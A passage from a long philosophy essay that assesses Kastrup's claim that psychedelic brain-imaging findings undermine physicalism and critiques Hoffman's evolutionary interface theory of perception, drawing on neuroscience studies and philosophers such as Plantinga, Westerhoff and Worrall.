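A physicalist could also accept simultaneous alters, and would expect each to depend on its own pattern of activity in the same brain. Simultaneous alters also would not support Kastrup's claim that dissociation in the universal mind looks like living bodies, because a patient's alters share one body, and the activity of one brain changes when they switch.

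### Less blood flow on psilocybin

Kastrup's argument against physicalism begins with an experiment. Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues (2012), in *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies*, gave volunteers psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, while they lay in a scanner. Each received 2 milligrams into a vein over one minute, roughly equivalent to a moderate dose by mouth. The researchers measured blood flow in 15 people. About six months later, they measured a signal that depends on blood oxygen in a separate sample of 15.

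Both measures fell in some regions and rose in none. The largest drops were in hubs that connect many other parts of the brain. In one hub, the posterior cingulate cortex, blood flow fell by up to 20% in some people. The volunteers in the blood-flow scans rated the experience's intensity at 6.7 out of 10 on average after five minutes. Those whose blood flow fell further in another hub, the anterior cingulate cortex, tended to report stronger effects, with a correlation of −0.55.

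An earlier study had found the opposite. It used a radioactive tracer to measure glucose use, which increased throughout the brain after people swallowed psilocybin. Carhart-Harris and colleagues suggested that the tracer, which works over a much longer period, might have picked up a rebound after the initial drop.

In 2016 the same group reported scans of people on LSD. Blood flow rose in the visual cortex, but magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons, showed weaker signals across much of the brain. The researchers trusted the magnetic measurements more, because a drug can act on blood vessels directly.

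### Does richer experience need more activity?

Kastrup (2016), in *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem*, does not claim that physicalists must expect total brain activity to rise. A drug could reduce unconscious processes by more than it increased conscious ones. His argument concerns only the neural correlates of consciousness, the parts or patterns of brain activity that physicalists identify with experience:

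1. A richer experience contains more information, because the person can tell more qualities apart or because the qualities change more often. A firework display is richer than a dark sky.
2. If experience is brain activity, this information must consist of more, or more frequent, changes in the neural correlates.
3. Such changes are metabolism, so the metabolism of the neural correlates must rise.
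4. Psychedelic experiences are extremely rich. In one study, 67% of people placed theirs among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives.
5. Scans have found no corresponding rise anywhere in the brain.

The second step is mistaken, because the amount of information in a system depends on how its parts vary together as well as on how often they change. Suppose, for example, that a random process decides once a second which of ten lamps are lit.

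| Arrangement | Average number lit | Average changes per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss controls all ten | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Each lamp has its own coin toss | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Each lamp is lit a tenth of the time, independently | 1 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

The second arrangement carries ten times as much information as the first with the same number of changes. The third carries nearly five times as much as the first with about one-third as many changes. So a physicalist can consistently hold that experience became richer while activity stayed the same or fell, even within the neural correlates.

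The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a related point about the 2012 scans in Scientific American's *This Is Your Brain on Drugs*. During some epileptic seizures, neurons across the whole cortex fire together in massive rhythmic bursts while the patient is unconscious. Koch thinks the pattern of firing carries the content of experience. He also suggested that some regions psilocybin quietens normally inhibit areas involved in emotion, so those areas could then play a larger part.

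Kastrup replies that areas released from inhibition should become more active, and the scans show no such increase. He thinks it would be an unlikely coincidence if a drop in unconscious activity hid a rise in conscious activity everywhere. But excitatory and inhibitory neurons are mixed throughout the cortex, and a scanner averages over large numbers of both, so opposite changes in the same place would not be much of a coincidence.

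Kastrup also argues that because scanners can detect when a sleeping person dreams of something as dull as a bronze statue, they should be able to detect a psychedelic vision. He thinks physicalists have ignored this comparison. However, the dream study he cites used a computer program that had learned to recognise patterns of activity in the visual cortex, so the dream's content showed up in the pattern. The baselines also differ, because a dream is detected against a background of sleep, while the psilocybin scans compared one waking state with another.

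### More varied and less synchronised

In Scientific American's *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness* (2018), the neuroscientist Anil Seth, Carhart-Harris and four colleagues answered an essay by Kastrup and Kelly. They said that the drop in blood flow had not replicated well and that greater diversity of brain signals was a more reliable finding. They measured diversity by how hard a recording is to compress, as with a computer file, because varied signals compress less than repetitive ones. Diversity rose with LSD, psilocybin and ketamine, whereas earlier studies had found that it fell in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

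The evidence is weaker for psilocybin than this suggests. *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state* reports that the increase was statistically significant on the main measures for LSD and ketamine, but not on any single one of them for psilocybin.

Kelly (2018), in *Further Response to the Psychedelic Neuroimaging Researchers*, calls the increases in compressibility scores "tiny". The scores lay between 0.98 and 0.99, and the drugs raised them by about 0.005 on average. Seth and colleagues had said that statistical significance and effect size matter, not magnitude. Kastrup answered that magnitude does matter when the change in experience is colossal. But nobody knows how much a vision should change the score, and the scores were already so close to the maximum that they could not have risen much.

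Kastrup's better objection is that diversity is close to randomness, while psychedelic experiences are often structured and meaningful. In *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness*, he compares the proposed explanation to static on a television. He is right that a high diversity score cannot by itself explain a meaningful vision. But the objection also counts against his own argument, because the measure of information he borrowed from Claude Shannon gives static a higher score than a film. If richness means structure and meaning, he can no longer use a count of distinguishable states to show that metabolism must rise.

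In *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) have since reported larger changes in how brain regions work together. They scanned seven people about 18 times each, before, during and after 25 milligrams of psilocybin by mouth and a dose of the stimulant methylphenidate. The main analysis included six people. If the ordinary day-to-day change in a person's pattern of connections counts as 1, the change was 1.10 on methylphenidate and 3.52 on psilocybin, about the same as the typical difference between two people (3.53). On psilocybin, regions whose activity normally rises and falls together became less synchronized, and separate networks became less distinct.

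The change in connections also accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on a questionnaire about mystical experience. That figure is probably inflated, because it combines ten psilocybin sessions with six methylphenidate sessions, and any measure that separated the two drugs would predict the scores fairly well. Still, the study makes it hard to defend Kastrup and Kelly's claim, in Scientific American's *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, that psychedelics alter brain activity only modestly.

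Desynchronisation may also explain the weaker magnetic signals. The fields of many neurons add up when the neurons are active in sync and partly cancel when they are not, so the signal can weaken even though each neuron is as active as before. Siegel and colleagues use this idea to reconcile weaker fluctuations with the increased glucose use that earlier studies found.

Kastrup himself raised the general problem in a 2014 email to Carhart-Harris, which he later published on the same blog as Kelly's essay. He objected that greater variance or power in a signal does not mean greater activity, since activity means metabolism. A co-author, Enzo Tagliazucchi, agreed that their study had measured variability. By the same standard, a fall in magnetic power does not mean a fall in activity, yet two of the four studies Kastrup lists as replications of the 2012 result rely on such a fall.

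### Blood flow and neurons

Other studies have found local increases. *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow* reports that relative blood flow rose in the hippocampus and part of the frontal lobe and fell in parts of the parietal and temporal lobes. This is not decisive, because a region's relative flow can rise merely because flow falls more elsewhere. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* lists an ayahuasca study in which activity in the primary visual cortex increased while people imagined things, which is the kind of local increase Kastrup says physicalists need.

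Recent experiments on mice raise doubts about all the scans that rely on blood flow. In *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Zirkel, Isaacson and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons and nearby blood vessels while mice watched moving stripes. After psilocybin, the neurons responded to the stripes as before, but the increase in blood flow lasted longer. With DOI, a different psychedelic, the increase was shorter. In a computer simulation, the longer response made brain regions look more strongly connected even though the simulated neurons had not changed. The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* describes a 2025 study in which DOI also disrupted the link between neural activity and blood flow, more in some regions than in others.

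In 2012, Carhart-Harris and colleagues tried to rule out a direct effect of psilocybin on blood vessels. They asked volunteers to hold their breath, which raises carbon dioxide and so increases blood flow, and found the same response with and without the drug. But vessels could respond normally to carbon dioxide and still respond abnormally to neurons. If the effect in mice also occurs in people, the 2012 scans are uncertain evidence that neurons became less active, and some of the connectivity changes that physicalists cite are uncertain too.

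### What idealism predicts

Seth and colleagues call their data "entirely irrelevant" to whether materialism is true. Kastrup objects that they cannot say this while presenting brain states as underpinning experience, and that metaphysical theories have to make sense of scientific findings. He is right that brain data could matter in principle, but the data favour idealism only if it leads us to expect something that physicalism does not.

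Kastrup holds that brain activity is how a person's experience looks from outside. On that view, as on physicalism, one might expect richer experience to come with more brain activity, so reduced activity would be equally puzzling for both. He and Kelly avoid this problem by treating the brain as a "reducing valve" that normally keeps most of a larger mind out of awareness. On their account, a psychedelic opens the valve, which appears from outside as lower brain activity. But Kastrup also accepts that activity rises during dreams, which he can explain as experience within the person's own mind. He could have given the same explanation if psilocybin had made the whole brain more active. Since his theory could fit either result, neither is much evidence for it.

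The extra experience also has to reach the brain at some point, because people rate it by pressing buttons, and later remember and describe it. So even if it comes from a larger mind, both idealists and physicalists should expect the brain to carry a record of whatever people can report.

The reducing-valve idea would make a distinctive prediction if opening the valve gave people information they could not otherwise have. For example, a volunteer on psilocybin might describe a picture that only someone in another room could see. Physicalists would expect the volunteer to do no better than chance. None of the imaging studies described here tested this. A failure would not refute Kastrup, because he could say that the drug had weakened the boundary without opening it to that particular experience.

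One of the main challenges to physicalism, according to Kelly, is near-death experiences during cardiac arrest or deep anaesthesia, when the brain seems unable to support consciousness. Unlike reduced blood flow, a vivid experience shown to have occurred without the relevant brain activity would contradict physicalism. But it is hard to establish when these experiences occur, because patients describe them only after they recover, and a memory of a long journey could have formed while the brain was failing or regaining function.

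## Whether the argument refutes itself, and whether it leads to idealism

Hoffman's evolutionary argument starts from organisms, food and reproduction, which biologists know about through their senses. He concludes that the senses do not reveal what exists. Many critics think this conclusion takes away the reasons for believing the premises.

Bagwell (2021), in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking*, uses the finches of the Galapagos Islands to explain the problem. On one island the finches have big beaks that can crack hard seeds. Biologists think that when food was scarce, birds with bigger beaks ate better and left more offspring. They prefer this explanation to the theory that a creator designed each species for its own island, partly because the island finches resemble finches on the South American mainland, which common ancestry would explain better than separate creation. But the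 question, the explanation and the evidence are all about birds, beaks, seeds and islands. Someone who doubts that these things exist loses the reason to prefer evolution to creation, and so cannot use evolution to justify the doubt.

In that article, Bagwell argues against philosophers who deny that ordinary objects exist but accept the particles that supposedly make them up. These philosophers can try to rewrite biology in terms of "particles arranged finch-wise". Bagwell answers that the rewritten theory would be too specific to explain much. For example, a hawk and a snake are both predators, but their particles are arranged quite differently. Hoffman can't even rewrite biology this way, because he thinks particles and the space they occupy are part of the interface. Bagwell (2023) argues in *Debunking interface theory* that Hoffman's position is also self-defeating.

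According to this objection, evolution might have given us misleading senses, but we could not then rely on those senses to find out that it had. Allan makes the stronger claim that three statements contradict one another: perception supports the theory of evolution, perception evolved by natural selection, and natural selection drives true perceptions to extinction. These statements are contradictory only if percepts that misrepresent reality can never be evidence about it. A smoke alarm sounds nothing like smoke, yet it is good evidence of a fire. But we trust the alarm because we have checked that it goes off when there is smoke, and Hoffman thinks such checks never get outside the interface. So he needs another reason to think that what biologists see is evidence of how perception arose.

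In his essay for the Psychonomic Society, Hummel objected that if the interface theory is true, we can never know it. Singh and Prakash replied that data never prove any scientific theory. That is correct, but data normally make a good theory more likely. Hummel worries that if rulers and clocks are as misleading as everything else we see, observations could not even make a theory more likely.

### Plantinga's argument about belief

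The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used a similar argument against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He pointed out in 1993 that natural selection favours behaviour that aids survival, whatever beliefs produce it. In his example, a man who wants to stroke a tiger believes the best way to do so is to run away from it, so he survives despite his false belief. Plantinga concluded that if evolution was unguided, the probability that human beliefs are mostly true is either low or unknown. He argued that someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution therefore has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two.

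Plantinga illustrated how low the probability might be by treating each belief as equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. The probability that at least three quarters of 1,000 beliefs are true is then less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. This calculation has the same weakness as counting all payoff functions as equally likely. Beliefs are not independent, because people combine them in many different plans. The man's mistake about stroking tigers would get him killed as soon as he wanted to avoid a tiger.

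Plantinga wants to show that accepting both evolution and naturalism is self-defeating. He can say that he avoids the problem because he accepts evolution but not naturalism. Hoffman can use the same strategy against realists, but Plantinga's doubt extends to reasoning, and Hoffman has to trust reasoning to trust his theorems.

### Reducing realism to absurdity

To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, adds 1, and gets a larger number. She doesn't have to believe the supposition. Hoffman could similarly borrow three claims from his opponents without believing them:

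1. People perceive organisms, food and space roughly as they are.
2. Natural selection among such organisms shaped human perception.
3. Natural selection drives roughly accurate perception to extinction.

If the last two claims are true, the first is probably false. Arguing this way avoids self-refutation, because if realists' beliefs undermine one another, that is a problem for realists, not for the person who points it out.

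But it shows only that realists should give up at least one of the three claims. Most would give up the third, which is not part of ordinary realism, and the simulations with many goals give them good reason to.

Even if realists had to accept the third claim, they would have reason to doubt perception but would not thereby know what reality is. Allan notes that physical objects could exist even if our senses misrepresent them. If a witness to a robbery turns out to have been asleep, the testimony is worthless, but there may still have been a robbery.

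Hoffman would reply that an accidental match between perception and reality is extremely unlikely. The philosopher Jan Westerhoff agrees, and in *The non-existence of the real world* (2022) he compares relying on such a match to planning one's finances around winning the lottery. But this estimate comes from theorems that treat erratic payoff functions as no less likely than gradual ones. And if perception preserves order because doing so helps animals with many goals, the match is not an accident.

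This strategy would also prevent Hoffman from using evolution to explain perception. In an interview that Allan quotes, he says that perceived distance represents calories. An apple 20 metres away looks further than one 2 metres away because reaching it would take more energy, and stars look about as far away as mountains because both are out of reach. This explanation assumes that bodies exist and use energy, and that some apples take more energy to reach than others. If Hoffman borrows these assumptions from realists only to refute realism, he cannot also use them in his own theory.

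### An abstract form of Darwinism

Hoffman wants to keep the evolutionary explanation, and in a handbook chapter he replies that he needs only the "algorithmic core" of Darwinism: variation, selection and retention. This core applies to anything that produces varied copies of itself, including ideas that spread from person to person. He compares organisms and DNA to a ladder that we can kick away once we have climbed it. He accepts that DNA does not exist when nobody perceives it, but says something else exists that makes us perceive DNA when we look.

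Bagwell says this reply leads to a "fatal dilemma", and it seems to. The abstract theory says that if some things leave more copies than others, their kind becomes more common. This is mathematics, so doubts about perception don't affect it, but for the same reason it can't show where human perception came from. If Hoffman adds that human perception arose through such a process, he needs evidence from things like finches, fossils and DNA, which we know about through perception.

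Hoffman's best answer is that the things we perceive, such as finches, can be evidence without being literally real. A person can learn from a stock-market chart that prices rose, although prices are not coloured lines. In the same way, finches could be a sign that something behind the interface varies, copies itself and competes.

However, the chart works only because the order of its points matches the order of the prices. What biologists see can likewise be evidence of natural selection only if it preserves facts about what descended from what and which came first. A strict interface does not preserve such relations. So Hoffman can use the evidence for evolution only if he gives up the strict interface, at least for relations of this kind.

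Allan makes a related objection about time. Evolution involves change from one generation to the next, but Hoffman says time is part of the interface. Hoffman could answer that he needs only an order of steps, like the counter in his model of conscious agents, not time as physicists describe it. That is a reasonable answer, but an order of steps is also a structure that perception would have to preserve.

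In *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories*, Hoffman and Singh reply that Bagwell wrongly assumes the mathematics of a scientific theory cannot "dethrone its fundamental concepts". Physicists' case against the idea that space-time is fundamental gives them some support, because it relies on theories formulated in terms of space-time.

But when physicists replace a successful theory, they normally explain why it worked. General relativity has no gravitational force, yet it implies that Newton's equations are very nearly right for most purposes. The observations that supported Newton therefore still count as evidence. Hoffman would similarly need to show how interacting conscious agents produce what looks to us like natural selection. If he succeeded, biology would be an approximately correct description of relations among the agents, which is more than a strict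 interface could provide.

### Logic and mathematics

Hoffman and his colleagues also have to explain why evolution has not made their reasoning unreliable. In a 2015 reply that Allan quotes, they say their result about perception does not imply that all our faculties are unreliable, and suggest that our mathematical and logical abilities may be accurate.

Selection could favour correct arithmetic even if it favours misleading percepts. Suppose two lions enter a cave and one comes out. An animal that concludes the cave is empty may be eaten, however lions look to it. The same arithmetic is useful for hunting, hiding and sharing food. But a percept that serves many purposes can benefit from accuracy for the same reason.

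Hoffman's own evidence shows that people do not reason reliably without help. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of common errors, which includes thinking that a bright young activist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People can correct this mistake by thinking more carefully, just as they can correct a misjudged slope by measuring it. Hoffman objects that people still perceive measurements through the human interface, but careful thinking still relies on human reasoning. If he trusts reasoning because people can use it to correct its own errors, he needs to explain why perception and measurement do not deserve similar trust.

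Even perfect logic would guarantee only the argument's steps, not its premises. As Allan puts it, knowing that two and two make four doesn't help someone count apples if the apples are really oranges. A proof about payoffs that peak at a middle amount applies to animals only if their payoffs peak that way, and we know about those payoffs from observation.

### What might lie behind the interface

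Suppose Hoffman is right that nothing we perceive resembles objective reality. This still leaves several possibilities about what reality is.

Kant's view is the closest to a strict interface theory. He thought that things in themselves affect us, but that we cannot know what they are like. If percepts preserve neither the properties of things nor the relations between them, Kant's conclusion seems the natural one. A Kantian would object both to Hoffman's claims about conscious agents and to a physicist's claim that reality consists of particles in space, because we could not know either to be true of things in themselves.

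Westerhoff argues for irrealism, the view that there is no world beyond our representations, on the grounds that an unknowable world explains nothing. Westerhoff thinks we should deny that such things exist, not merely suspend judgement, because otherwise we would have to take seriously the possibility of blue-cheese moons beyond the observable universe. So one can accept much of Hoffman's argument and conclude that nothing, conscious or otherwise, lies behind the interface.

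But an unknown reality may explain something. After someone moves a target, walking with closed eyes, a tape measure and a laser still give matching distances. A common cause would explain this agreement, even if we knew nothing else about that cause. Westerhoff would reply that causes also exist only within our representations. But then nothing beyond the representations explains why they fit together so well.

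Structural realists think we can know how things are related without knowing what they are like in themselves. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall defended this view with an example from the history of optics. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out equations for how much light a surface reflects. He thought light was a vibration in an invisible substance called the ether. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but they derive the same equations from electromagnetic theory. Fresnel had correctly described how the brightness of reflected light depends on the angle of the incoming light, even though he was wrong about what light is.

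Structural realism fits the evidence that people exaggerate slopes but give higher estimates for steeper ones. Structural realism allows perceptions that don't resemble reality, but it is incompatible with a strict interface, which doesn't preserve the relations between real things either.

Hoffman objects to inferring structure from perception because, by the Invention of Space-Time theorem, our experience of space entails nothing about objective reality except a minimum number of states. The mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's structural realism in 1928. Suppose someone numbers six coins from a pocket and says that coin 1 is "before" coin 2, coin 2 is "before" coin 3, and so on. The coins now have the structure of a queue, but only because of how that person chose to number them. If knowing the structure of the world means knowing only that *some* relations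 have the right form, it is little more than knowing how many things there are.

Structural realists can answer that they mean relations that affect what happens, not every relation someone could define. Moving the target changes a relation that affects all three measurements, while renumbering the coins changes nothing. Hoffman's theorem doesn't rule out this answer, because it limits only what we can deduce.

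Ordinary physicalism is also still possible. In *Nonveridical biosemiotics and the Interface Theory of Perception*, Khumalo and Hendlin (2024) agree with Hoffman that no organism perceives veridically, but they think organisms perceive external objects indirectly, through representations. Their examples include ultraviolet light, which burns our skin although we cannot see it, and a gun, which a person can recognise as dangerous without knowing how it works.

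These examples show that perception is incomplete, not that it describes the world in entirely the wrong terms. Khumalo and Hendlin also treat veridical perception as a one-to-one match with the object, so someone who thinks perception preserves only order could agree with them. They accept less of Hoffman's theory than they seem to, but they show that a moderate version of it fits well with ordinary biology.

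### Hoffman's reason for choosing conscious agents

Hoffman prefers conscious agents to these alternatives because of the hard problem of consciousness. In a 2019 passage that Allan quotes, Hoffman attributes the lack of progress on that problem to the assumption that perception reveals a reality that exists when nobody perceives it.

But giving up that assumption does not lead specifically to conscious agents. A Kantian who regards brains as appearances would also expect attempts to derive experience from them to fail. Hoffman's model does not explain any particular experience either. The main advantage of consciousness is that each of us seems to know from our own case that it exists, and Kastrup's argument from parsimony also begins there.

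Allan also argues that Hoffman's theory depends on the realism it rejects. When critics ask how people could land a spacecraft on Mars without perceiving reality, Hoffman answers that an interface can support perfectly predictable actions. Allan replies that this makes the landing sound like moving an icon with a joystick. Engineers needed theories about planets and rockets, which scientists had tested on things nobody had yet observed. For example, general relativity implied that black holes were possible, an implication Einstein disliked. Hoffman has said that general relativity had a "deeper insight into reality" than Einstein did.

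A video game player who works out how fast objects fall on one level may be able to predict how a ball will move on a level nobody has played, without knowing anything about circuits. Allan's view that players could not predict much beyond the rules they know without understanding the hardware is therefore too strong. Physicists could likewise be discovering the rules of our interface. But the player's prediction succeeds because something in the program makes objects fall the same way on both levels. Successful predictions in physics are therefore evidence that our theories capture some structure of reality, even if they are wrong about what has that structure.

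Allan also discusses Hoffman's example of virtual tennis. The two players can be confident they are in the same game only if they believe something outside their minds, such as a computer, connects them. Hoffman can accept this, because in his theory a network of agents plays the same role. He relies on a shared reality, but he does not have to say it is physical.

The charge of borrowing is more convincing when applied to evidence. Hoffman uses evolutionary biology to argue against physical objects and the mathematics of particle physics to describe agents, but no experiment has yet confirmed a new prediction of his own theory. The successes of biology and physics would support conscious realism only if Hoffman could derive them from it.

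### Do we know our own minds?

Hoffman's preference for consciousness depends on our knowing our own experience better than we know the physical world. But natural selection also shaped our knowledge of minds, including our own.

Hoffman's group already accepts that evolution can make us wrong about other people's minds. Singh and Prakash cite research in which women underestimated men's sexual interest, while men who thought themselves more attractive were more likely to overestimate women's. They argue that such errors increase the chance of having children.

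Similar errors may affect self-knowledge. *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* suggests that people may deceive themselves, for instance about their own intentions, to deceive others better. A man who sincerely believes he is being generous may be more persuasive than one who knows he wants something in return. Westerhoff adds that people commonly assume they see in equal detail across their whole visual field, though only a small area in the centre is sharp.

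The theorems about payoff functions also apply to the beliefs a person can form by introspection about the possible states of their own mind. If every payoff function is equally likely, the probability that selection favours beliefs that preserve the order of those states approaches zero as the number of states grows. Critics can reject this conclusion by rejecting the assumption that every payoff function is equally likely. Hoffman accepts that assumption, so he needs a reason to exempt introspection.

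Hoffman has a good reason to exempt the existence of experience from his argument. Even if I am wrong about what I feel, I still seem to feel something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would disagree. In 1991 he used the idea of a computer interface to argue that consciousness is a "user illusion", a simplified picture of what the brain is doing. On this view, Hoffman is right about interfaces but fails to see that experience is one too. Still, it is hard to believe that a severe pain only seems to hurt, so Hoffman can reasonably reject Dennett's view.

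However, Hoffman's model includes much more than the existence of experience. In it, minds have distinct experiences and perceive, decide and act in separate steps, and Hoffman is inclined to think that their decisions are free. This picture comes largely from introspection, so by his own reasoning it could be another useful simplification. Only the existence of some experience is clearly safe from the evolutionary doubt, and Kantians, structural realists and most physicalists already accept that.
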